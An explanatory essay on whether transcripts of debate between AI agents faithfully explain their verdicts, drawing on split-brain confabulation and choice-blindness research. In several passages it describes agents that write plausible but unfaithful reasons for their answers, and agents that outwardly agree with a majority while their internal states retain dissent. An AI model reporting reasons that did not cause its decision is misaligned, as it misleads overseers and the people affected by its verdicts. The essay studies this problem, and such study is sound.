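# Do Transcripts of Deliberation Between AI Agents Explain the Decision?

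## What is a deliberation transcript, and when would it explain a verdict?

In multi-agent deliberation, several AI agents discuss a case in writing and return one decision, called the verdict. Each agent is a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, working under its own instructions. Often all the agents are copies of one model. The transcript is the readable record of the messages they exchanged before the verdict. It looks like the minutes of a committee, and developers often offer it as the explanation of the verdict. It explains the verdict only if the messages helped produce it. Language models can write fluent arguments for almost any conclusion, so a similar discussion might have appeared whatever caused the verdict.

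### How a deliberation runs

AI agents usually deliberate through multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version. Copies of a model first answer separately. A program then pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's next prompt, asks for an updated response, and repeats this for a set number of rounds.

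In their worked example, two agents count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Agent 2 correctly answers 595, and Agent 1 answers 225. After reading the correct solution, Agent 1 recalculates and gets 560. One round later, it answers 595 and writes that it agrees after reviewing the other solutions. That message is equally consistent with Agent 1 having found its mistake and with it having copied Agent 2's answer.

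Debate designs tend to be similar. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies containing 151 distinct designs. In 72.2 per cent of the designs, every agent could communicate with every other; 86.1 per cent passed messages on word for word, and 94.7 per cent limited the agents' memory to the current debate. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) used a typical protocol with three agents. Each agent first answers independently, then in every later round receives the question, its own previous response and the previous responses of the other two.

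An aggregation rule then turns the agents' last statements into one verdict. The agents decide collectively in 52.3 per cent of the surveyed designs, and a judge model decides in 39.1 per cent. Among the 97 designs with a formal decision rule, Motger and colleagues found majority voting in 46.4 per cent and consensus, where the agents talk until they all agree, in 20.6 per cent. Judges usually read the whole log, but some designs give them only a summary. *When Debate Helps* (2026) describes a system that uses a judge only when the final vote ties and gives it only the final candidate responses. An early argument that no final response repeats cannot reach this judge directly, however prominent it looks in the transcript.

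### What the log leaves out

A plain message log omits the agents' instructions. In the role-based debates of *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), one agent is told to act as a skeptic and search for inconsistencies, while another may consult supporting documents. Someone who reads only the messages will not know that the skeptic had to object to something, and will take its objections for discoveries about the case. The prompt for later rounds also tells each agent to evaluate whether the others offered stronger evidence or reasoning, and to state whether it keeps or changes its answer. An agent that switches will therefore tend to write a sentence about the strength of the evidence. Small differences in prompt wording can also alter a debate. Du and colleagues found that prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

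Transcripts also omit private reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they reply, and the companies that sell access to them withhold it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, no setting returns the raw text. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but the company's recent models return an empty field by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with optional summaries. A sample usage record on that page lists 1,186 output tokens (fragments of words), of which 1,024 were hidden reasoning. If an agent in a debate wrote in that proportion, the transcript would contain about a seventh of its text.

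Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined agents that gave in to a majority and found that their activations still carried the premise behind their original answer, even though the log of such a debate shows only agreement.

### Why readers take the log for an explanation

Some systems record much more than messages. *AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026) simulates a courtroom to predict whether a young offender will be rearrested within three years. A prosecutor agent and a defence agent alternate through openings, rebuttals and closings, and a judge agent delivers the verdict in the seventh turn. Each advocate writes a private strategy before it speaks. The judge keeps a private belief (a yes or no, a confidence and its reasons) and updates it after each pair of speeches. The system logs all of this, and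 the paper presents the result as a highly interpretable form of explainable AI.

The log is much of the reason to run a trial instead of using a simple prompt. A trial used about 11 to 14 times as many tokens as a single prompt with step-by-step reasoning, and it was only negligibly more accurate than the best simple prompts. Chun and colleagues justify the extra tokens by citing steadier scores, finer control and, above all, transparency.

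Yet they also write that readers should treat the transcripts as "plausible rather than faithful explanations". This is hard to reconcile with their claim in the same paper that experts can trace exactly how demographic features and criminal history influenced a prediction, since that would require a faithful record. They base their caution on evidence that the agents' stated confidence did not track accuracy. That evidence bears on whether a verdict is right, but leaves open whether the transcript identifies the verdict's causes.

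One trial printed in full shows how much a detailed log can explain. The defendant is 22, with two prior arrests. The prosecutor's opening places both arrests within the last five years, although the printed case facts give no dates. The judge's ruling repeats this claim and wrongly predicts rearrest with 70 per cent confidence, so the prosecutor's words very probably shaped the wording of the ruling. They may also have shaped the prediction. The log records the judge's belief as "no" at 40 per cent beside the prosecutor's opening and as "yes" at 65 per cent beside the defence's, and this timing suggests that the prosecutor's opening changed it. But the debates ran at a setting that makes a model's output vary from one run to the next, so the belief may have changed by chance. Distinguishing these explanations would require a replay, which means running the trial again from a saved point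 with the prosecutor's opening removed.

In *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning*, Bandara, Hewa and colleagues (2025) make a bolder claim for a different arrangement, which they call a "consortium". They criticise systems in which a model writes a justification for its own decision, and hold that in theirs explainability "emerges naturally" from the visible differences between models and from the preserved outputs. Several different models answer the same prompt in parallel, without seeing one another's outputs. A separate reasoning agent then reads all the answers and composes the final one, and it alone has authority over the decision. Strictly, this is not debate, because the models never reply to one another.

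Isolating the models is valuable because no answer in the consortium can be a copy of another. But the preserved outputs show only what the reasoning agent was given, not how it used them. Psychiatric diagnosis is one of the uses that Bandara and colleagues describe. If the agent discards one model's diagnosis as an outlier, it does so inside another model call, and any rationale it writes has the same standing as the self-justifications that the researchers set out to replace.

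### Faithful, plausible and post hoc

The terms for this problem come from research on explaining single models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that writers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's decision. For a system of several agents, a faithful explanation identifies what produced the verdict. In the paper's example, which also concerns recidivism, a judge sees a risk prediction with an explanation attached and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because people trust it when they shouldn't.

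Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. In their example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided. A transcript could similarly help a loan officer catch mistakes without explaining the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that a claim of "inherent" interpretability is unproven until someone tests it, and this applies to the consortium.

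*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' accounts of themselves are plausible by default, because training on human text rewards human-sounding answers. Even the human accounts they imitate may be unreliable, since people can also confabulate, giving sincere but false accounts of their own conduct.

Reasoning is post hoc when the model produces it after the decision is settled, so it cannot be a cause of that decision. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that although a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning is not necessarily a cause of the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer that the model has fixed before it writes any reasoning.

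Post hoc reasoning is not necessarily unfaithful, as Lanham and colleagues note. An agent might settle on an answer at once, for good reasons, and then report those reasons correctly, even though writing them down had no effect on the answer. Reasoning can also be unfaithful without being post hoc, if the text affects the answer in some way other than through the argument it states. Faithfulness comes in degrees, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found. The practical question for a transcript is how much of the verdict's history it describes correctly, and in which kinds of cases.

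### What produced the verdict and what supports it

In an invented example, a lender has three agents, A, B and C, assess a loan application. The lender may approve the loan only if the applicant's income is stable and the collateral, the property that secures the loan, is sufficient. In the first round, A and C say approve and B says refuse, arguing that the collateral is weak. In the next round, all three say refuse, and the log records B's argument as the reason.

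That log may contain a good justification. If the collateral is weak, the rule forbids approval, and the refusal is correct no matter how the agents reached it. An appeals officer could check whether the collateral is weak by having it valued, without running any model.

A causal explanation has to meet a different test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns tools that describe a model's internal states in words, draws on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation. In that account, an explanation consists of claims about what would happen if someone altered the thing explained. In the loan case, "the agents refused because B showed that the collateral was weak" implies that A and C would have stuck with approval if B had not made the argument. That claim may be false even if everything said about the collateral is true. Whether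 it is true also matters to applicants, because if A and C give way to any confident objection, the agents may refuse the next applicant despite excellent collateral and give an equally fluent reason.

The connection between B's message and the verdict depends on four conditions, each of which can fail separately: the discussion changed something, an agent's stated reasons influenced that agent, its message influenced the others, and the verdict follows from what the agents said.

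Suppose A and C would have switched to refusal anyway if they had looked at the application again without seeing B's message. Then the discussion made no difference, and a reader relying on the log would credit B with a change that a second look, or chance, would have caused.

B also may not have favored refusal for the reason it gave. It wrote that the collateral was weak, but something else in the file, such as the applicant's occupation, may have swayed it, or it may have been instructed to play the skeptic. Similarly, if A writes in the second round that the collateral point persuaded it, something else may have changed its position.

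A and C may have responded to the argument in B's message, to the bare word "refuse", or to B's confidence. The strength of their agreement as evidence depends on which of these swayed them. Batra and colleagues write that three agreeing agents may supply three pieces of evidence, or one decision copied through a network. They conclude that a transcript alone cannot establish when a peer changed a model's decision or what in the message changed it.

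Under the lender's rule, weak collateral is enough for refusal, so the verdict here follows from B's argument. However, a majority vote turns the agents' final statements into a verdict by counting their answers, whatever their reasons. If A had refused because it now doubted the income, the vote would have been the same, and a log that attributed A's refusal to the collateral argument would have been wrong. B also needed only one other agent to switch to refusal for a majority, so undoing only A's change or only C's would not change the verdict, but undoing both would reverse it.

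When several agents deliberate, a passage can also explain the verdict well but its author's vote poorly. B may have written its paragraph on the collateral post hoc, after settling on refusal for some other reason, and that paragraph may still be what changed the minds of A and C.

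## What do split-brain studies show about explanations of one's own acts?

When a loan officer reads in the log that the collateral argument persuaded agent A, the only evidence is A's own statement. Psychologists usually have the same problem with people, because they seldom know the cause of an act well enough to check the reason a person gives. Split-brain patients are an exception, because an experimenter can prompt an act through one half of the brain and then question the half that controls speech. The patients' answers are the best-known examples of confabulation.

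### The operation and the divided visual field

The corpus callosum, the largest bundle of nerve fibres in the brain, is the main connection between the two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading between them. Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga describe the classic result of this surgery as a disconnection syndrome, a breakdown of communication between the hemispheres. The syndrome is easy to miss. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) recount in *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness* that patients seemed so little changed that the researcher Roger Sperry began to wonder what the corpus callosum did. Sperry's laboratory first studied cats and monkeys, and in the early 1960s a graduate student there, Michael Gazzaniga, began testing human patients.

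Each hemisphere of the brain receives visual information from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. In an intact brain, the corpus callosum then passes that information to the other hemisphere. After the operation, information about a picture shown on the left stays largely in the right hemisphere, as long as the patient doesn't have time to look directly at the picture. Experimenters therefore show it for only a fraction of a second.

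In most people the left hemisphere controls speech, and each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand. Split-brain patients can therefore name a picture on the right but not one on the left, although they can point to the matching object with the left hand. According to a researcher at UC Santa Barbara, they also cannot name a comb they feel with the left hand, but they run it through their hair when told to use it.

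### The test of patient P.S.

The most famous of these patients was a right-handed boy known as P.S. *A Divided Mind*, by LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), describes his history. He had severe convulsions at about the age of two, and at ten his seizures returned and resisted treatment. In January 1976 surgeons cut his entire corpus callosum. For the tests he sat about a metre from a screen and looked at a dot in its centre while a projector showed words to one side of the dot for 100 to 150 milliseconds.

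P.S. could not speak with his right hemisphere, but he could use it to understand written and spoken language and to spell out answers in Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. To question that hemisphere alone, the examiner left the key word out of the spoken question and flashed it on the left of the screen. When the examiner asked what "blank" he would pick and flashed "job", P.S. spelled "automobile race". When someone asked him aloud what he wanted to do for a living, he said he would be a draftsman.

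A 2014 review, *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, describes a famous test by Gazzaniga and LeDoux. They showed a chicken claw to P.S.'s left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to point to cards that went with what he had seen. He chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said that the chicken matched the claw and that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

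P.S.'s explanation was right about the chicken but wrong about the shovel. The experimenters could tell because they had chosen the pictures and knew that the shovel matched the snow scene shown on the left. The hemisphere that controlled P.S.'s speech had received the claw, and P.S. could see his left hand resting on a shovel. He supplied a sensible link between the claw and the shovel.

This trial alone leaves some room for doubt, because shovels do go with chicken sheds. There is less doubt about trials in which the experimenters flashed commands to P.S.'s right hemisphere. After the command "stand up", he stood, and when they asked him why, he said he had needed to stretch. LeDoux and colleagues call this pure confabulation, because the left hemisphere had no access to the instruction. The 1977 tests support that assumption. On every trial in which P.S. spelled an answer to a word flashed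 on the left, he could not say what the word was.

Proving that P.S.'s explanations were invented therefore required knowing what had caused the act and that this cause had not reached the hemisphere that controlled speech. P.S. had neither piece of knowledge when speaking. A listener could not have detected the invention from the answers alone, because standing up to stretch is a plausible thing to do.

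### The interpreter hypothesis

Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that continually produces explanations for what a person does and feels, whether or not it has the relevant information. On this view, P.S. already had the habit of explaining before the operation, which made the habit visible by depriving the interpreter of facts. Gazzaniga and LeDoux originally linked the habit to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that a mismatch between what people expect and what happens is stressful, and that they act to reduce the stress. A patient who finds himself standing without knowing why can reduce it by coming up with an explanation.

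Split-brain patients explain their moods in the same way. Gazzaniga showed the right hemisphere of another patient, V.P., a film in which one person throws another into a fire. She said she had seen only a flash but felt scared, and suggested that she might dislike the room or that Gazzaniga was making her nervous. The feeling had apparently reached her left hemisphere without information about what caused it.

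These demonstrations have a weakness as evidence that the interpreter is in the left hemisphere, because they ask for a spoken explanation and in most patients only the left hemisphere can give one. In *The Left Hemisphere's Role in Hypothesis Formation* (2000), Wolford, Miller and Gazzaniga instead used a guessing game that required no speech. Two events occurred in random order, one more often than the other. If the more common event occurs 75 per cent of the time, a player who always guesses it will be right 75 per cent of the time. A player who looks for a pattern and guesses that event on 75 per cent of trials will be right on only 62.5 per cent (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Two split-brain patients tended to match the frequencies when playing with the left hemisphere, as healthy people do, and came closer to always guessing the more common event when playing with the right. This is consistent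 with a left hemisphere that looks for explanations even when events are random. But the result comes from only two patients, and searching for patterns in events is quite different from explaining one's own conduct.

### How divided are these patients?

Almost all split-brain research rests on a small group of patients, and their operations differed. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) note in *Split-Brain* that surgeons cut all the connections between the cerebral hemispheres in some patients, only the corpus callosum in others, and an intermediate number of connections in some. LeDoux and colleagues wrote that the patient P.S. had shown more language in the right hemisphere than any other split-brain patient, and that his case showed what is possible rather than what is typical.

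In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the textbook account. They studied two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. Like earlier patients, they could not compare pictures across the midline. But they could report the location, orientation and identity of things anywhere in the visual field well above chance, and it made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in speech. This held even on trials where they were highly confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious perceiver.

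Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that cross-cueing could explain the results. One hemisphere might slightly move the eyes or face, and the other might have learned to read that movement, so the patient could give the correct spoken answer without unified conscious control. De Haan and colleagues, who include Pinto and Volz, add two other possible routes, which are the nerve pathways below the cortex that surgery leaves intact and the partial control each hemisphere has over the arm on its own side. They agree that the evidence cannot yet settle whether these patients have one consciousness or two. They also suggest that patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they could not identify or name what they saw. *Visual integration across fixation* reports experiments with one patient, D.D.C., which suggest that his automatic visual processing was split between the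 hemispheres but became unified when the task forced him to work deliberately.

Research on incomplete operations suggests that the surgical details matter more than previously thought. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, a brain-imaging study led by Tyler Santander, found that a small share of the fibres at the back of the corpus callosum can keep the hemispheres fully integrated. This conflicts with the traditional view that each part of the structure, from front to back, supports different functions, so a partial cut should remove some and spare others. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, by Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, found a similar result in behaviour. Patients with complete cuts showed the expected disconnection, but a patient who had kept part of the splenium, the rear end of the corpus callosum, performed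 as if the whole structure were intact.

If some fibres between the hemispheres survived surgery, a patient might know why his left hand chose a shovel. Surgeons operated on P.S. before magnetic resonance imaging could show whether any fibres remained, so the best evidence that the cut worked is that he could not name what appeared on the left. Even if some information did get through, his account of standing up was still false. But it would be less clear why he gave it, since he might have had part of the truth available and not used it. The dispute over whether split-brain patients have one consciousness or two therefore casts more doubt on the idea that the talking hemisphere knows nothing of what the other one does than on the finding that people can explain their acts fluently and wrongly, which it weakens only slightly.

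### Explanations from intact brains

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people with intact brains also often explain their actions without knowing what caused them. In one study, presented as a consumer survey, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which was the best, and explained why. The pairs were identical, but the shares of shoppers choosing each one, from left to right, were 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent. Shoppers credited qualities such as the knit or the workmanship, and nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

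This proof is weaker than the one for P.S., because it concerns the group. Without any effect of position, about 13 people would have chosen the rightmost pair. In fact 21 did, and nothing shows which of them would have chosen differently had the order been different. (Choice-blindness experiments, which secretly swap the thing a person chose, later made case-by-case proof possible.)

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people infer the causes of their judgments from theories they share with those around them about what usually makes people like or choose something, rather than observing those causes. In another study they describe, people read a file about a woman applying for a job. The experimenters varied details such as her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The readers rated her on several qualities and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other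 people, who had not read the file, guessed how much such details would influence someone. The readers' reports agreed closely with the outsiders' guesses, but for most of the ratings neither matched the real effects, except that both groups were accurate about what influenced ratings of her intelligence.

That exception matters for transcripts, since a report can be correct because the usual theory happens to fit the case, even if the person giving it knows no more about the cause than a stranger does. Finding that a few accounts are true would not show that they came from inside knowledge.

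Nisbett and Wilson's paper drew several objections. In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out that the shoppers had no way to see the effect of position, because each made one choice from one arrangement and the effect appears only when someone compares many choices. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014) that position may not have been the immediate cause. Shoppers who inspect the stockings from left to right, and switch whenever the latest pair seems at least as good as the best so far, will often choose a pair on the right. Their choice would then rest on a judgment of quality, as they said, and order would have affected that judgment. Wilson conceded in 2002 that the original claims went too far. The studies also don't show how often people misidentify the causes of their acts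 in ordinary life, because the experimenters picked causes that few people would think to mention.

### Thoughts spoken during the work and reasons given afterwards

In the most useful reply, *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report information accurately while it is in short-term memory, the small store of what they are currently attending to. Someone who thinks aloud while multiplying 36 by 24 will say things like "four sixes are twenty-four, carry the two". This is a concurrent report, in which the speaker voices thoughts that the task already requires, without explaining anything.

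Ericsson and Simon thought that a retrospective report, which comes after the task, could still be accurate if the person gave it immediately and recalled specific thoughts. A general question such as "why did you choose that?" is riskier, because people can answer it without recalling anything, and will infer a reason if they remember none. Nisbett and Wilson asked questions of this kind in many of their studies. On Ericsson and Simon's account, the results of those studies are sound but apply to only one type of report, and not to thinking aloud.

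Later evidence supports treating thinking aloud and explaining separately. In a meta-analysis of 94 studies, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did a task, but instructions to explain or describe their thinking did change performance. Explaining is extra work, and it can alter the thinking it is supposed to report. Wilson and colleagues found something similar for preferences. They asked some people to write down why they liked or disliked a set of puzzles before rating them. Those people's ratings were much less accurate predictors of how long they then spent on each puzzle than were the ratings of people who hadn't given reasons.

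### Which of the two an agent's message resembles

A message in a multi-agent debate can contain both thinking aloud and explanation after the fact. In the gem-counting example of Du and colleagues, Agent 1 recalculated and got 560, and its message included the arithmetic. This resembles thinking aloud, but there is more reason to think that the written steps helped cause the answer. A person's spoken words are mostly a by-product of the work, whereas a language model generates each new word from the text so far, so a figure it has written down can feed directly into the next step. Early readout, which forces the model to answer before it has written any of the steps, can test whether this happened in a given case.

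Agent 1 later said that it agreed after reviewing the other solutions, but it gave this reason because it was asked for one. Agents in a debate are sometimes prompted to explain why they changed their answers. Ericsson and Simon distrusted this sort of question, and some prompts even suggest what explanation to give.

When a model reasons privately before replying, its hidden chain of thought is the nearest thing to thinking aloud, and the whole message is closer to a retrospective report. Explanations given in later rounds are even further from thinking aloud. In a protocol like that of Batra and colleagues, an agent that explains in the second round why it first said "approve" works largely from text that any reader of the log also has. It is still the same model and may react to the question as it did before, but a fluent account of its first answer could equally be a guess, like those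 the outsiders made about the job applicant.

Such a guess can affect later decisions even if it is wrong. If an agent wrongly says in the second round that the collateral argument changed its answer, it will read that statement in the third round and may stick to "refuse" because of it.

### When a log would be confabulated

The comparison with P.S. is about what the evidence can prove, and it doesn't depend on whether AI systems have experiences. It applies only where an agent makes claims about its own conduct, because only those claims can be confabulated. If agent A writes "B's argument about the collateral changed my mind," that is a claim about A's own conduct, while "The collateral is weak" is a claim about the loan.

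To show that A's claim is false, researchers would need independent knowledge of what changed its answer, as the experimenters had with P.S. They could replay the round many times, sometimes with B's full message and sometimes with only the word "refuse". If A switched just as often without the argument, yet credited the argument whenever it was there, the stated reason would have made no difference. As with the stockings, this might establish a pattern across runs without proving what happened in any single one. But researchers can return an agent to exactly the same starting point, which they can't do with a shopper.

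A false explanation is not necessarily a confabulation. P.S. was sincere, and he gave the wrong reason because the right one had not reached the hemisphere that controlled his speech. A log offers no direct evidence of sincerity, but researchers can test whether the process that wrote the explanation had access to information about the real cause. For a single agent this is often unclear, because the same model produces both the new answer and the reason for it, with no cut like the one between P.S.'s hemispheres. In *Silent Dissent*, the activations of agents that gave in to a majority still contained at least some of the missing information, which makes the agreement in the log look more like compliance than like P.S.'s account of the shovel.

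The closest match to P.S. is a system in which one model explains what others did. Suppose the lender adds a fourth model that receives the agents' messages and votes and writes a summary for the applicant, but never sees the instruction that told B to act as a skeptic. If that instruction produced the refusal, the fourth model could identify it only by a lucky guess. It will probably cite the collateral, which appears in the messages and would plausibly explain the vote.

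## What do choice-blindness studies show, in people and in language models?

Choice-blindness experiments can show that an individual's explanation is false, whereas the stocking study could only show a pattern across shoppers. A researcher asks someone to choose between two things, secretly gives them the one they rejected, and asks why they chose it. If the person praises a feature that only the substitute has, that feature can't have been the reason for their choice. As with P.S., the researcher knows something the speaker doesn't, but people in these experiments have intact brains.

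### Choosing one face and defending another

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) introduced the method in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, using a card trick with 120 participants. The experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table, and on some rounds asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. On three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other woman's photograph behind the chosen one and slid that across instead. The photograph was out of sight for about two seconds.

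Two participants saw how the trick worked because the experimenter made a mistake performing it. The other 118 went through 354 swaps. They detected 46 of these, or 13 per cent, by the strictest count, which required some sign of detection during the round itself. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions and finally explained the trick. Anyone who then claimed to have noticed something was asked to sort through the pictures and find the swapped ones. Counting every swap identified this way, including those found by people who also wrongly picked unswapped pictures, raised the total to no more than 26 per cent.

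Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. They noticed slightly more swaps with unlimited time, but not when the two faces looked less alike. Even people with unlimited time and dissimilar faces caught at most 27 per cent of swaps on the spot. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have noticed if someone had tried to swap the faces.

Johansson and colleagues also gave the recorded reasons to raters who did not know which ones followed a swap. The raters found no difference in length, laughter, emotion, detail or confidence between reasons for real choices and reasons for swapped ones. After a swap, people commented more often on their own motives, but only in 5 per cent of reports.

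The reasons varied more in content than in tone. Some people cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others cited features that only the chosen face had, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a woman who looked solemn. Many remarks, such as that she had a nice face, would have suited either picture. The first kind of explanation was certainly made up, the second was apparently a true report of the original choice, and the third could not be classified as either.

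### Moral and political opinions

People may have no real preference about which of two strangers is prettier, and so nothing to remember. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, therefore tried the method on moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One group rated general principles and the other rated controversies then in the Swedish news. Some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper attached to the page. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed the opposite statements beside the same ratings. Someone who had agreed that large-scale state monitoring of email should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

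Participants read two reversed statements aloud and explained their ratings. They either corrected the reversal or said afterwards that something had felt wrong for 44.4 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed controversies. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally against their own original view at least once. Three raters could estimate fairly well from the arguments alone how strongly each speaker now "agreed" with the reversed statement. For example, someone whose opinion had moved from 2 to 8 gave arguments that matched a rating of 8.

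People corrected reversals more often when their original rating was more extreme. But they still missed 31.4 per cent of reversals where they had marked 1 or 9, the largest reversals possible. Weak preferences therefore explain only part of the effect, unless many people who mark the end of a scale have no real opinion. Hall and colleagues considered that possibility and found it unattractive because it would also undermine most other surveys.

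During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, the same laboratory tried to reverse people's whole political profiles. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked people how they intended to vote and had them rate twelve issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. While each of 113 participants filled in the form, the experimenter secretly filled in a second one favouring the other side, then stuck it over the first. Participants corrected only 22 per cent of the altered answers they had to explain. One person suspected a trick; the others who made corrections said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale.

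The experimenter then added up the answers with the participant. For 92 per cent of participants the total pointed to the coalition they had not favoured, and all of them accepted it as their own. When asked again about their vote, they moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards that coalition on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with 1.7 millimetres among 47 people whose answers nobody had altered. The paper's headline figure of 48 per cent willing to consider changing sides includes the 12 per cent of participants who were undecided both before and after, so the manipulation can account for only about a third of participants changing or losing their allegiance. An Argentine replication, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions.

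### Defending a swapped answer changes later ones

False explanations matter more if they affect later choices, and in the face experiments they did. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) found that when the same pair came up again, people were more likely to choose the face they wrongly believed they had chosen before.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether giving reasons contributes to the change in attitudes. In the first experiment, 140 participants marked their opinions on a tablet, which moved two of the answers across the midpoint of the scale. The experimenters randomly assigned people either to read out and confirm the displayed answers or to explain them as well. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. Both groups'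 opinions shifted towards the false answers, but the shift was considerably larger among those who had given reasons. It was still present a week later. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results.

Because participants were randomly assigned to explain or not, explaining very probably caused the extra shift. They came up with their reasons after giving their first answers, but those reasons then influenced their later answers. An agent's mistaken account of itself might have the same effect in a debate.

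How long such changes last probably depends on the topic. For faces, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found an immediate change in preference that had disappeared a week later. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to the rival candidate, but claims this only for the time of the test.

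### Did the participants really not notice?

A participant might notice a swap and say nothing to avoid embarrassing the experimenter. Hall and colleagues tried to make objecting easy. They told participants that the experimenters had no moral or political agenda and would not argue. Participants could also correct an answer without accusing anyone, because ticking the wrong box is a familiar mistake. Hall and colleagues add that participants seemed genuinely surprised when they learned of the swap. This suggests that they were not staying silent out of politeness, but someone who had felt slightly uneasy and dismissed the feeling might also be surprised.

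The Argentine study found some evidence of such unease. People were less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they did not detect the alteration. Johansson and colleagues' raters heard no difference in confidence, but they were judging tone of voice and wording, which might not reveal a small doubt. Some participants probably sense a mismatch without concluding that anything is wrong.

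The most interesting challenge is *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* by Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013). They repeated the face experiment, but for some choices an expert interviewer guided participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80 per cent of swaps. The researchers put the figure for the original procedure at about 20 per cent. They conclude that people usually don't know how they made a decision but can find out through particular mental acts.

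The first half of that conclusion is easier to accept than the second. A person has to remember which face they chose to detect a swap, and careful recall evidently helps with that. But a person can remember the face perfectly and still be wrong about why they chose it, like the shoppers who knew which stockings they had picked but misjudged the reason. The result does show that choice blindness depends heavily on how experimenters ask the question, as Ericsson and Simon's account would predict.

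### Swapping the choices of paid annotators

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to the people who help train language models. Developers commonly show annotators two responses from a model, ask which is better, and use the preferences to train the model further. Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of responses. On four of those pairs, Wu next showed them the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. The page did not include the other response or indicate whether this one had been A or B.

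The annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent, and 39 of the 50 annotators objected to none. One annotator had picked a response explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because the name is linked to the planet Venus. The response swapped in for it wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the annotator praised this substitute for "specific and accurate information".

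Yet only a minority of the undetected swaps led to explanations that were demonstrably invented. Wu had language models sort all 200 justifications by content, without telling them which ones contained an objection, and then checked the sorting by hand. Of these, 42 (21 per cent) drew on the substitute, 69 (34.5 per cent) drew on the response the annotator had chosen, and 71 were too vague to assign. Wu interprets the 69 as a sign of implicit memory. A more mundane possibility is that these annotators did not read the new page closely and wrote down why they had preferred the response they remembered, in which case their explanations may have been good ones.

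The 9 per cent is also a low estimate of how many swaps people noticed, because an annotator who wrote only that the displayed response was poor counted as not having detected the swap. Nine people who had never objected to a swap described it in a questionnaire at the end. They may have noticed at the time and carried on, or worked it out when asked. They are less likely than the people in the park to have kept quiet out of politeness towards an experimenter, but people doing a paid online task have their own reasons not to stop and complain.

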